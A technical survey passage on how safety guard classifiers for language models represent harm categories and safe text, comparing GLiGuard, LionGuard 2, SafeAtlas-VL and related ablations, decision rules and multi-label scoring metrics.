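In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems that supervise language models, using 11 harm categories and a separate "Benign" set. They wanted a list of harms that was exhaustive and balanced but still manageable. They rejected taxonomies with over 50 categories as too granular, and others as unbalanced because they had several categories for cyber attacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment combined.

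Waibl and colleagues' prompt set has 100 examples of each of 11 harms and 300 benign prompts. If a system catches 90% of the prompts in a category, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Dividing the same 1,100 harmful prompts among 50 categories would leave 22 in each and double the margin. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline cases, so their categories have cleaner labels than real traffic would.

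Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, instead collected more than 150 real policies, from social media rules to guidance for lawyers, and used GPT-4o to extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules in eight domains. They argue that a category such as privacy means different things on a social network and in a human resources department. Testing each rule separately can also show which rule a guard fails to enforce.

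Kang and colleagues could cover rare harms because they had language models write the examples, over 100,000 in total. Each unsafe text breaks a known rule, and a matching safe text covers the same topic without breaking it. But there are 400 categories, so each has about 250 examples on average, including the safe ones.

The results varied widely by domain. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 (out of 100) on cybersecurity and 5.3 on risks drawn from the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's older text-only moderation model scored zero on finance and law, presumably because its categories covered neither. A single average would hide these gaps, so fine-grained test categories are useful even if a guard model has only a dozen outputs.

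Rare categories are harder to avoid when training on human labels. Jigsaw's 160,000 comments include only 478 threats. Splitting those into threats of violence, blackmail and so on would leave some labels with a few dozen examples. In Aegis 2.0, the nine categories that came from free-text answers have few examples, and Ghosh and colleagues were still collecting more examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors.

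Agreement also falls as the categories get narrower. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared four models with native speakers on 300 videos. The best model reached a kappa of 0.42 on whether a video was harmful. When it also had to name the main harm from a list of 13, it matched the speakers' choice only 29% of the time, or 54% if their second choice counted. So about a third of the mismatch (25 of 71 points) was over which of two harms to put first, a choice that multi-label annotation doesn't require.

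Merging categories hides this kind of disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues report that their model predicted the right category up to 94% of the time after they grouped the categories into broader themes. On OpenAI's test set, for example, "Profanity" counted as correct for a sexual text. This scoring is reasonable if both categories lead to the same action, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to allow swearing and block erotica.

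It is less clear whether finer categories improve the safe-or-unsafe verdict. Ghosh and colleagues trained the same model on the same samples, once with only the core categories listed in the prompt and once with the finer ones added. The longer list raised the average F1 from 0.787 to 0.803. Most of the gain came from one test, XSTest, while the score on OpenAI's prompts fell from 0.789 to 0.759. After they added the synthetic refusals to the training data, the shorter list scored slightly higher, at 0.813 against 0.808.

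## GLiGuard and LionGuard 2, which give safe text its own output

DuoGuard and OpenAI's 2022 classifier have no output for the text as a whole, so they can represent safe text only as a row of zeros. GLiGuard and LionGuard 2 have one output per harm and another for the overall verdict. Fastino Labs released GLiGuard in May 2026, and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released LionGuard 2 in 2025. The overall verdict can conflict with the harm outputs, and the two systems resolve that conflict differently.

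### GLiGuard reads the category names with the text

GLiGuard is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, so it processes the whole input at once and produces scores instead of generating words. The input starts with a list of tasks and their possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe" for the first task and the names of the harms for another, and ends with the text to be judged.

GLiGuard puts a special marker token before each label. Every token can attend to every other, so the encoder's vector at the marker for "violence" depends on both the text and the label. A small two-layer network then turns each marker's vector into one logit. GLiGuard uses the same network for every label, whereas DuoGuard has 896 separate weights for each category. Any difference between GLiGuard's scores for hate and violence therefore has to come from how the encoder processes the label names.

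Zaratiana and colleagues use a softmax with ordinary cross-entropy for tasks that have exactly one right answer. These tasks are to decide whether the prompt is safe, whether the response is safe, and whether the response refuses the request. They use sigmoids with binary cross-entropy for the harm categories and eleven kinds of jailbreak. The total loss is the sum of the losses for all tasks, plus a term that discourages overconfident predictions.

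### "Benign" as a fifteenth label

The harm taxonomy has fourteen categories, the last of which is "Other". The harm task also has a "benign" label, which makes fifteen outputs.

The training texts come from WildGuardTrain, a public collection of prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe. Zaratiana and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assign one of the fourteen harms to each unsafe text, while safe text got the "benign" label automatically. The question about butchering a chicken therefore has a 1 for "benign" and fourteen zeros, so training on it raises the "benign" score and lowers the other fourteen.

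GPT-4.1 chose a single category for each text, so every label vector contains exactly one 1. The labels are therefore multi-class, as in the original Llama Guard data, even though the outputs are multi-label.

The "benign" label also adds no information about safety. It is 1 exactly when the text is labelled "safe", so the "benign" output and the safe/unsafe output learn the same distinction from the same judgments.

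All-zero vectors can still occur during training. To prepare the model for incomplete label lists, training removes each candidate label from the input with a probability of 15%. If this removes a text's only positive label, the remaining targets are all zeros, whether the text is safe or harmful. The safe/unsafe task normally stays in the input and still distinguishes the two.

### When every score is below 0.5

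GLiGuard assigns every harm label that scores at least 0.5. If none does, it picks the label with the highest score, so the answer is never empty.

This fallback works well when each text is labelled with only one harm. For example, an extortion message might fit violence, non-violent crime and privacy violation equally well, and GPT-4.1 might assign each of those categories to a third of similar messages. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly would score each category at 0.33, even though the message is certainly harmful. DuoGuard's maximum rule would class the message as safe, whereas GLiGuard would pick one of the three harms and class it as unsafe.

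The table compares the two rules on invented scores. Both verdicts use only the harm task and leave out the separate safe/unsafe output.

| Text | Benign | Highest harm | GLiGuard's rule | Maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion message | 0.01 | 0.33 | unsafe | safe |
| Chicken question | 0.45 | 0.30 | safe | safe |
| "Like a gun?" | 0.35 | 0.40 | unsafe | safe |
| Article quoting a racist speech | 0.60 | 0.55 | unsafe | unsafe |

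In the last row, "benign" and hate both score above 0.5. This contradiction is possible because a high sigmoid score for one label doesn't lower the score for another. GLiGuard resolves it in favour of the harm label.

Given the same harm scores, GLiGuard's rule flags every text that the maximum rule flags. It also flags a text when all fifteen scores are below 0.5 and the highest is for a harm. The "benign" score can therefore prevent a flag only when no harm reaches 0.5. For example, a harmless text with a violence score of 0.55 counts as unsafe even if its "benign" score is 0.99.

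### A harm label overrides "safe"

The paper's default rule combines the tasks into a final verdict. A text is unsafe if the safe/unsafe output is "unsafe" or if the harm task returns anything other than "benign", so the harm labels can change "safe" to "unsafe" but never the reverse. However, a detected refusal makes the verdict on a response "safe".

Zaratiana and colleagues used the same trained model to test four versions of the rule on prompts. The figures are F1 scores out of 100.

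| What can make a prompt unsafe | OpenAI moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe output only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Plus harm labels | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Plus jailbreak labels | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Plus both | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

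Combining the safe/unsafe output with the harm labels gives the best average, 0.7 points above the safe/unsafe output alone. The gain comes almost entirely from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. SimpleSafetyTests contains no safe prompts, so a rule that can only add flags cannot lower the score there. On the other three tests, adding the harm labels lowers the average from 82.0 to 80.6. For traffic that is 97% safe, the safe/unsafe output alone may well be the better choice.

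On responses, average F1 was 82.7 with or without the harm labels. The labels raised F1 on HarmBench by 2.1 points and lowered it slightly on the three other tests.

This ablation changes only how the outputs are combined. Zaratiana and colleagues didn't train a version without the "benign" label or without the harm task, so their results can't show whether either one makes the classifier more accurate.

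The rule for the released model is broader than the paper's default. According to Fastino, a prompt counts as unsafe if any of the three tasks flags it, as in the last row of the table. A developer who follows this rule should expect more false alarms than the headline results imply.

### GLiGuard's accuracy and its mistakes

With the default rule, GLiGuard's average F1 on prompts was 87.7. Llama Guard 4, which is forty times as large, averaged 82.5. The best model in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 89.4. It is a multilingual guard with seven billion parameters and is unrelated to the *POLY-GUARD* benchmark. On responses, GLiGuard came second, 1.4 points behind Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to process a short text, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard.

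The average includes some weak results. GLiGuard scored lower than Llama Guard 4 on OpenAI's prompts (69.0 against 73.5) and on the XSTest responses (74.3 against 88.9). WildGuardTest comes from the same project as GLiGuard's training data.

Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed GLiGuard's errors by hand. The model labelled "Her email inbox." a privacy violation, "Like a gun?" violence, and a question about asking someone on a date sexual content. Short fragments like the first two give a classifier little evidence for any label, including "benign". A rule that always picks the strongest label can then assign a harm on weak evidence, though the paper doesn't give the scores needed to count the false alarms this caused. Other errors were probably mistakes in the test labels, such as one benchmark's labelling of "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe.

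Stepanov and Smechov (2026), a competing team, found lower accuracy for GLiGuard when they compared it with their own guard models in *Opir*. On twelve safety tests, GLiGuard's average F1 was 0.691, and that of their largest model was 0.805. On seventeen tests of categories, the average accuracies were 0.399 and 0.543. Stepanov and Smechov trained their models on parts of the Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard data, which also appear among the tests, so part of their lead comes from the models' familiarity with that data.

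Opir's taxonomy of 996 labels goes further, with a "safe and benign" branch that has 28 labels below the top level, for texts such as counterspeech, defensive cybersecurity and general medical information. A hard negative can get a label that records why it is harmless, where GLiGuard has only "benign". Opir's largest model still scored lower than GLiGuard (0.503 against 0.725) on the main set of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Stepanov and Smechov suspect that GLiGuard trained on similar prompts, but Zaratiana and colleagues name only WildGuardTrain as its training data.

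### LionGuard 2 adds one output for the whole text

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua et al., 2025) describes a classifier for Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in a single sentence. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into 3,072 numbers, which a small network then classifies. Tan and colleagues trained only this network, which has 0.85 million parameters and can be retrained in less than two minutes.

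Two shared layers feed seven heads. Six are for harm categories, and the seventh estimates whether the text is unsafe at all. The seventh head has about 4,200 parameters, only 0.5% of the network.

LionGuard 2's seventh output is a single sigmoid for "unsafe". Safe text, such as a recipe, is therefore still labelled with all zeros, but unlike in DuoGuard, one of those zeros means that the text as a whole is safe. This output can do the same job as GLiGuard's softmax over "safe" and "unsafe".

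Four of the six categories have two levels of severity:

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | discriminatory remarks | calls for harm or violence |
| Sexual | unsuitable for minors | explicit |
| Self-harm | thoughts of self-harm, or encouragement | ongoing or imminent self-harm |
| Misconduct | socially condemned | illegal |
| Insults | no levels | |
| Violence | no levels | |

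A text that reaches level 2 also counts as level 1. The hateful head's label is therefore (0, 0) for a text without hate, (1, 0) for a derogatory stereotype and (1, 1) for a call to attack a group. Its first sigmoid gives the probability of at least level 1, and its second gives the probability of level 2. OpenAI's 2022 classifier similarly had one output for hate and another for threatening hate.

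All seven heads train together with binary cross-entropy and equal weights. With p for each predicted probability, the loss for one text is

L = ℓ(u, p_u) + Σ_c [ ℓ(a_c, p_c1) + ℓ(b_c, p_c2) ]

Here u is 1 if the text is unsafe, a_c is 1 if it reaches level 1 in category c, and b_c is 1 if it reaches level 2. Insults and violence have no b_c term.

This loss allows the level 2 probability to exceed the level 1 probability, although a text can't be at level 2 without being at level 1. When it does, the published code, *lionguard2.py*, replaces both numbers with their average. For example, if the hateful head gives 0.30 for level 1 and 0.60 for level 2, both become 0.45, which removes the level 2 flag at a threshold of 0.5. The code makes no such adjustment between the "unsafe" output and the categories.

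### What the extra output contributes

The training set has 26,207 texts, and about 13% of them are unsafe. All of these roughly 3,400 texts are positive examples for the "unsafe" output, while the self-harm output has positive examples only from self-harm texts. If each unsafe text had one harm, an average category would have about 570. The larger number of positive examples is a plausible reason for the extra "unsafe" output to help.

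Tan and colleagues report that the binary head helps, but they give no figures. They write in one place that it consistently raised overall F1, and in another that it raised the F1 of the categories. A rise in overall F1 could come from using a better score for the verdict, while a rise in category F1 would mean that the extra training signal improved the shared layers. Without an ablation, the size of either effect is unknown.

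The main results compare LionGuard 2 with other systems, using its "unsafe" output to decide whether it flags a text. Every other system counts as flagging a text if any of its categories is above the threshold.

| Test set (F1) | LionGuard 2 | Llama Guard 4 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| RabakBench, Singapore English | 88.1 | 60.6 | 69.6 (Amazon) |
| RabakBench, Tamil | 66.6 | 73.0 | 73.4 (Google) |
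| SORRY-Bench | 73.7 | 58.7 | 62.5 (Llama Guard 3 8B) |
| BeaverTails | 73.7 | 67.0 | 76.4 (Amazon) |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.5 | 77.5 | 82.2 (Llama Guard 3 8B) |

The extra output probably explains little of the large lead in the first row. When Tan and colleagues trained the same network only on public English datasets, its average F1 was 45.3, compared with 80.3 when they trained it only on Singaporean comments.

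The verdict is much more accurate than the categories. Across all of RabakBench, LionGuard 2's F1 was 40.0 for violence, 56.1 for insults and 72.6 for hate at level 1. A developer can reasonably use the verdict to block text and give reviewers the category as a rough guide.

### 1,800 flags without a category

Tan and colleagues counted how often the overall "unsafe" output and the categories contradict each other on 43,075 texts from five benchmarks. In 4.19% of cases, the overall output flagged a text but no category did. In 0.70%, at least one category flagged a text but the overall output did not. On Singapore English, the overall output flagged a text without any category doing so in 9.99% of cases.

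About 1,800 texts were marked "unsafe" with no reason given. A moderator has no category to route these texts by, and a user who asks why one was blocked can't get a specific answer.

Tan and colleagues call the mismatch conservative, but their figures don't support their conclusion that no harmful text escapes. About 300 texts had a category above the threshold but a verdict of "safe", so a developer who used only the verdict would let them through. The count also excludes texts that both kinds of output missed.

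SORRY-Bench is a cleaner test because all 6,090 of its prompts are unsafe. The overall "unsafe" output flagged about 194 prompts that no category flagged, and missed about 32 that some category caught. Using this output instead of the highest category score therefore catches 2.7 percentage points more of the prompts. There is no matching figure for safe text, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

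The classifier also depends on the company that supplies the embeddings. GovTech Singapore now offers LionGuard 2.1, which uses embeddings from Google's Gemini.

### SafeAtlas-VL, with a "none" category and five levels

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) separates the verdict from the categories more completely. It presents a dataset of 1.5 million images, user requests and responses, and guard models trained on it. Each item is labelled with one of fifteen harm categories or "none", and has a separate label for one of five levels from "safe core" to "unsafe core".

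For requests and responses, the levels come from the disagreement between three existing guards, among them Llama Guard 4. If all three call a request safe, it is "safe core". If they disagree, it goes into one of three middle levels, depending on which guards flagged it. Wang and colleagues checked this order on requests with known labels:

| Level | Share of requests that were unsafe |
|---|---|
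| Safe core | 2.7% |
| Safe-leaning disputed | 21.1% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% |
| Unsafe-leaning disputed | 84.7% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% |

LionGuard 2's levels describe how serious a harm is, whereas these levels mainly describe how likely a text is to be unsafe. For example, a mild insult is "unsafe core" if all three guards flag it, but a veiled death threat is not if the guards disagree about it.

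Only "safe core" items have the category "none". Requests at the second level have a harm category, although four in five of those checked were safe. For these requests, the category records which harm the text might contain. Aegis 2.0 has a similar group of doubtful texts.

The guard chooses the category with a softmax over sixteen classes, so "none" competes directly with the harms and a text can have only one of them. A separate part of the model estimates the level. It computes a single risk number r and compares it with four thresholds in increasing order:

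P(level > k) = σ(r − β_k), with k running from 1 to 4

If r is 1 and the thresholds are −2, 0, 1 and 3, the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.12. The probabilities can only decrease because the thresholds increase, so this design doesn't need the kind of repair used in LionGuard 2's code. The final risk score is 100 times the average probability, which is 58 here.

This part also trains with binary cross-entropy. The natural label for "safe core" would be four zeros, which is unambiguous here because it marks the bottom of a single scale. But Wang and colleagues soften the labels to reflect the blurred boundaries between levels. With their settings, the targets for "safe core" are about 0.31, 0.02, 0 and 0, so a model that fits them exactly gives such text a risk score of 8 rather than 0.

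The five levels seem to help. Models that generated one of the five levels averaged an F1 of about 78 on eleven tests, compared with about 68 for models trained on two levels. But the two-level version discarded every item in the middle levels, so it had less training data and none of the disputed cases. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from finer labels and how much from more and harder examples. Adding the risk score and softened labels raised the average to between 80 and 81.

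The largest SafeAtlas model averaged 81.2 and the best competitor 76.8. Wang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test, from 20 on several to 65 on OpenAI's prompts, while most competitors used their built-in decision rules. Some of the lead may come from that tuning. The thresholds also vary too widely for a developer to assume that 50 separates safe from unsafe.

The same model's categories were correct for 76.7% of 3,900 items. That test left out every item labelled "none", so it doesn't measure how well the model recognises harmless text. Wang and colleagues base the verdict on the risk score alone, so an item can have both a high risk score and the category "none", and no rule reconciles them.

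### Choosing a rule for the conflicts

A separate safe/unsafe output can learn to catch harm that no category covers if its labels are assigned independently of the categories. The texts in WildGuardTrain had safe/unsafe labels before GPT-4.1 assigned harm categories, so GLiGuard can learn from those labels that a text is unsafe even when none of the named categories fits. If a developer instead marks a text unsafe only when at least one category is 1, a text whose only harm is unlisted gets labelled safe. The output can then flag such harm only by generalising from the listed categories.

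The policy is also harder to change when the safe/unsafe output is independent of the harm categories. A hospital can remove "Regulated Advice" from GLiGuard's list of harms, but the safe/unsafe output has learned to treat some medical advice as unsafe and may still flag a correct answer about dosage. With DuoGuard, the hospital could just ignore the output for that category. Llama Guard's training avoided this problem by changing the label to "safe" when the violated category was missing from the policy.

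When the outputs conflict, the verdict depends on which rule is used. The table shows the verdict under each of four rules for two such conflicts, with a threshold of 0.5 and without GLiGuard's fallback.

| Rule | "Unsafe" 0.60, highest harm 0.20 | "Unsafe" 0.45, highest harm 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Either can flag (GLiGuard) | unsafe | unsafe |
| Overall output decides (LionGuard 2) | unsafe | safe |
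| Highest category decides (DuoGuard) | safe | unsafe |
| Both must flag | safe | safe |

The first rule misses the least harm but causes the most false alarms, because each output's false alarms add up, as they do across DuoGuard's twelve outputs. The last rule causes the fewest false alarms but misses any harm that either output misses.

A developer can also design the outputs so that one kind of conflict can't occur. Instead of estimating the probability of violence directly, the model estimates how likely violence is if the text is unsafe, and multiplies:

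P(violence) = P(unsafe) · P(violence | unsafe)

If a text scores 0.45 for "unsafe" and 0.90 for violence given that it is unsafe, its final violence score is the product, 0.41. No category can then score higher than the overall output, so at a shared threshold a text can't be labelled both violent and safe. It can still be labelled unsafe without a category, which is correct for an unlisted harm. The drawback is that a wrongly low overall score lowers every category score.

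The remaining conflicts between LionGuard 2's outputs can be used to find errors. Its misconduct category covers any harm that the other categories don't, so when outputs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Checking for contradictions identifies about 2,100 errors in the 43,075 benchmark texts without using the correct labels. A developer could find similar texts in live traffic and send them to annotators first.

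## Experiments that compare binary and category training

Guard models usually differ in data, size, policy and output format, so comparing two finished models can't show whether training on categories improves the safe/unsafe verdict. Testing this requires an experiment that changes only the labels. Deng and colleagues didn't run one for DuoGuard, and Zaratiana and colleagues varied only the rule that combines GLiGuard's outputs. A few other studies come closer to such an experiment.

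### Four versions of a small classifier

Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) ran an early direct test in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with about 67 million parameters, on NVIDIA's first Aegis dataset, the predecessor of Aegis 2.0. After cleaning, they had 8,637 training texts, 37% of them safe, and 1,037 test texts, 401 of them safe.

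Training had two steps. The first taught the model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with the same label ended up close together and texts with different labels far apart. The second trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. With binary labels, the first step pulls a question about drugs and a racist insult towards each other because both are "unsafe", although they have little else in common. With category labels, the two can stay apart as long as both are far from the safe texts. This is a plausible reason why category labels would improve the verdict.

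The four setups changed the labels in one or both steps:

| Setup | Embedding | Classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully binary | one model, safe or unsafe | one, safe or unsafe | 87.46% | 86.56% |
| Separate models | seven models, each for safe text and one harm | seven, and a text is safe only if all agree | 84.67% | 84.91% |
| Shared embedding | one model, "safe" and every harm as separate classes | seven, with the same rule | 88.04% | 86.99% |
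| Fully multi-class | the same shared model | one, "safe" or one of the harms | 88.14% | 87.06% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that keeping the categories distinct in both steps works best, but the evidence is weak. The multi-class setup classified 914 test texts correctly and the binary one 907. If the two disagreed on 51 texts, the multi-class setup would have been right on 29 and the binary one on 22, a split that could easily arise by chance. The settings for this comparison list a single random seed and no training data held back for validation, so the team seems to have picked the winner on the test set.

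Other choices affected accuracy as much as the choice between binary and category training, or more. In a separate test, accuracy varied between 87.46% and 88.33% across embedding sizes, with no clear trend. Training the embedding on all the data instead of a fifth of it raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points.

The larger gap in the table is between the second and third rows. Both methods use seven classifiers and the same rule, but the one with the shared embedding classifies 35 more texts correctly. So if a developer wants one classifier per harm, training them on a shared embedding seems much better than training seven separate models.

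The third and fourth rows also come closest to testing all-zero labels. The third row treats a text as safe when seven classifiers all output "no", while the fourth has a separate "safe" class. With the same embedding, their results differ by one text. But the seven classifiers don't cover hate, profanity, self-harm, threats or sexual content involving minors, which make up 134 of the 636 harmful test texts. The shared embedding had also already learned "safe" as a class, so the third row isn't a pure all-zero design.

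Every text had exactly one label. When annotators had chosen several categories, the team generally kept the first. The experiment therefore compares binary with multi-class training and does not test multi-label training.

### Hateful memes with one label or three

*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) compared coarse and fine labels on memes, which combine a picture with a short text. The memes came from Hateful Memes, a dataset that labels each meme hateful or neutral. Three annotators added two yes-or-no labels to 2,030 of them. "Uncivil" describes a rude or dismissive tone, and "intolerant" describes content that attacks groups or pluralism. Half of these 2,030 memes were neither, 31% were both, 13% were only uncivil and 6% were only intolerant.

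The team used two open models that read images and text, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. There were four training configurations: no fine-tuning, training and testing on the same kind of label, training on one kind and testing on the other, and training on all three labels together. These are the results when the models had to predict the original label, hateful or neutral:

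| Labels used in training | LLaVA accuracy | LLaVA F1 | Qwen accuracy | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Hateful | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Uncivil and intolerant | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Training on the fine labels alone worked about as well as training on the hateful label. This is less surprising given that "hateful" and "intolerant" agree on 89% of the memes. Training on all three labels raised accuracy by 3 points for LLaVA and 5 for Qwen, or about 12 and 20 more memes classified correctly in a test set of 407.

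Repeated runs give a weaker result. Herrmann and colleagues trained each configuration with five random seeds and measured accuracy on the validation memes. Adding the fine labels raised LLaVA's average accuracy on hatefulness from 0.64 to 0.73, well beyond the variation between runs. Qwen's average rose only from 0.65 to 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.09. Joint training lowered average accuracy on intolerance from 0.77 to 0.75 for LLaVA and from 0.76 to 0.69 for Qwen. Some of Qwen's variation between runs came from answers with no readable label.

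Even LLaVA's gain may not come from finer categories. Three more people, two of them experts, made the new labels, so joint training also gives the model a second set of human judgments on nearly the same question. A control would need the same three people to relabel each meme as hateful or neutral, so that both versions had the same number of human judgments per meme.

Herrmann and colleagues also report how the errors divide between false alarms and misses:

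| Model | Target | Harmless memes flagged | Harmful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | hateful | 1% | 75% |
| LLaVA | intolerant | 9% | 52% |
| Qwen | hateful | 4% | 58% |
| Qwen | intolerant | 9% | 36% |

They conclude that fine labels make models miss less harm without a substantial increase in false alarms. But the target changes along with the training labels, so the rows for each model measure success at two different tasks. The target could have stayed the same for the models trained on all three labels, but the published error rates don't cover those models. GPT-5.1, which was not fine-tuned, had balanced errors on both targets, so balanced errors don't depend on training with fine labels.

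The rise in false alarms also matters more where harmful content is rarer than in this dataset, in which over a third of the memes are hateful. Among 1,000 messages of which 960 are safe, a false positive rate of 1% gives about 10 false alarms and a rate of 9% gives about 86. A developer could make much the same trade-off between missed harm and false alarms by lowering a binary classifier's threshold.

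### Adding severity levels

*BingoGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained to detect harmful responses and rate their severity on four levels. In an ablation, removing only the severity task from training changed the results too little to matter. For the version built on Llama 3.1 8B, average F1 on three public tests went from 84.1 to 84.5, and the detection rate on the project's own test went from 79.2% to 78.9%. A smaller version built on Phi-3 gained 0.2 points on the public tests and 0.3 on the project's own.

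Learning to classify text as safe or unsafe did seem to help with predicting severity. A model trained only on severity had an F1 of 69.3 averaged over the levels, compared with 78.4 for the full model. The severity task had only 2,600 examples, while the full model also trained on about 52,000 queries and responses labelled safe or unsafe. The extra data probably explains the higher score, which suggests that plentiful, simple labels can help a model learn scarce, detailed ones.

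The effect on the verdict was negligible, whereas Wang and colleagues found a large gain for SafeAtlas. However, their two-level version also had less training data.

### All zeros or an explicit "safe" class

No experiment published up to December 2026 seems to train the same guard model on the same texts twice, once with safe text labelled as all zeros and once with an explicit safe class. Two recent studies examine all-zero labels but don't make that comparison.

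da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained small classifiers to reproduce the verdicts of Llama Guard 3 8B on roughly 97,000 prompts. Seven sigmoids cover the harm categories, and seven zeros mean "safe". The team found that rebalancing the categories was the only decisive ingredient in training. This fits the chest X-ray results, where weighting helped the rarest diseases most, but it concerns how to train on all-zero labels rather than whether to use them.

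The other study is about images. Tissera, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Class Presence Likelihood for Robust Multi-Label Classification with Abundant Negative Data*, argue that a separate output for "none of these" is redundant because all zeros already represent that case. They didn't test such an output. Instead, they added a term to binary cross-entropy that scores whether the image contains any class at all, using only the existing outputs. Their formula for the probability of "any class" simplifies to the sigmoid of a weighted average of the logits:

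p_any = σ( Σ w_c z_c / Σ w_c )

The weight w_c is 1 for a class that is present and 0.02 for one that is absent. If no class is present, all weights are equal, so the average is unweighted. The extra loss is −log p_any for an image with at least one class and −log(1 − p_any) for an image with none.

In the half-trained network from the earlier examples, the term mostly adds weight to the ones and has little effect on the zeros of a safe text. For the chicken question, with logits of −4, −1 and −5, p_any is only 0.03, and the gradient for violence barely changes, from 0.27 to 0.28. For the threat against a religious group, p_any is 0.81, and the gradient goes from −0.12 to −0.21 for hate and from −0.27 to −0.36 for violence.

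Tissera and colleagues tested the term on photographs of sewer pipes, chest X-rays and everyday scenes, with about half the images in each collection labelled all zeros. Average F1 over the classes rose in all fourteen validation comparisons, for example from 38.5 to 43.8 for one network on everyday scenes. Mean average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose in thirteen, so the term did more than shift the scores. But F1 for recognising images with no class fell in eleven of the fourteen comparisons on test images, usually by about a point or less.

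For a guard model, that second measure corresponds to recognising safe text. An extra signal about whether any harm is present might therefore improve the category predictions but make the verdict slightly worse, at least at a fixed threshold of 0.5. These results come from images, and a developer could choose a new threshold, so they are only a reason to measure both.

### How a classifier that flags nothing can score 0.95

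The scoring method can also decide which label design looks better. Suppose a classifier labels the threat against a religious group as hate but misses the violence, so it predicts (1, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Three common methods treat this differently:

- **Exact match** counts the share of texts whose whole label vector is right. This text counts as wrong.
- **Per-example F1** compares the predicted and true categories of each text, then averages over texts. This text scores 0.67.
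- **Per-category F1** collects the hits, misses and false alarms for each category over the whole test set. This text is a hit for hate and a miss for violence.

The safe/unsafe verdict is a fourth measure, and by that measure the prediction is correct.

For a text with a set of true categories Y and a set of predicted categories Z, per-example F1 is

F1 = 2 · |Y ∩ Z| / (|Y| + |Z|)

where |Y| is the number of categories in Y. If a text is safe and the classifier correctly flags nothing, both sets are empty and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The software has to fill in a value by convention, either 0 or 1.

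When most texts are safe, that convention determines almost the entire score. If 95 of 100 texts are safe, a classifier that never flags anything scores 0 on each of the five harmful texts and either 1 or 0 on each safe text, depending on the convention. Its average is therefore either 0.95 or 0.

The table adds two classifiers. The second catches four of the five harmful texts, assigns each exactly the right categories, and wrongly flags three safe texts. The third flags every text and assigns the right categories to all five harmful ones.

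| Classifier | Exact match | Per-example F1, 0/0 = 1 | Per-example F1, 0/0 = 0 | F1 for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches 4 of 5, flags 3 safe texts | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Flags everything | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If 0/0 counts as 1, the useful classifier scores barely higher than the one that flags nothing. Exact match has the same weakness. If 0/0 counts as 0, the classifier that flags everything scores highest, because a safe text scores 0 whether or not it is flagged, so false alarms don't lower the score. Only the F1 for "unsafe" is clearly higher for the useful classifier than for the others.

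An explicit safe class hides the problem without solving it. If a safe text has the label "benign" and the classifier predicts "benign", neither set is empty and the text scores 1. A classifier that always answers "benign" therefore gets 0.95, the same score as under the first convention. Anyone comparing the two designs would have to remove the "benign" label before scoring, because otherwise the design with that label could score higher just for having it.

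Per-category averages can mislead in a similar way. If fourteen harms average an F1 of 0.50 and "benign" has 0.95, including "benign" raises the average to 0.53 without any improvement on harm. F1 is also 0/0 for a category with no examples in the test set and no predictions. With very few examples, F1 is defined but unstable. Zheng and colleagues' test set has two texts about sexual content involving minors, so one miss would halve recall.

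*Comparing published multi-label classifier performance measures* (Metz, Spolaôr and colleagues, 2015) recommends comparing every multi-label result with a baseline that ignores the input and uses only label frequencies. For safety data, that means publishing the score of a classifier that flags nothing, and sometimes of one that flags everything. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of Polish guard models, includes a baseline that always answers "unsafe". Its F1 is 0.438 when averaged over "safe" and "unsafe", so its F1 for "unsafe" alone must be 0.876, which could be mistaken for the score of a good guard model. The score is this high only because about 78% of the test texts are unsafe.

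### Why the verdict and the categories need separate scores

On the *PL-Guard* test, HerBERT, a fine-tuned Polish model, was best at assigning the fourteen Llama Guard categories, while Llama Guard 3 8B was slightly better at separating safe text from unsafe. A developer who only blocks text would choose Llama Guard, but HerBERT might suit one who routes flagged messages to different teams.

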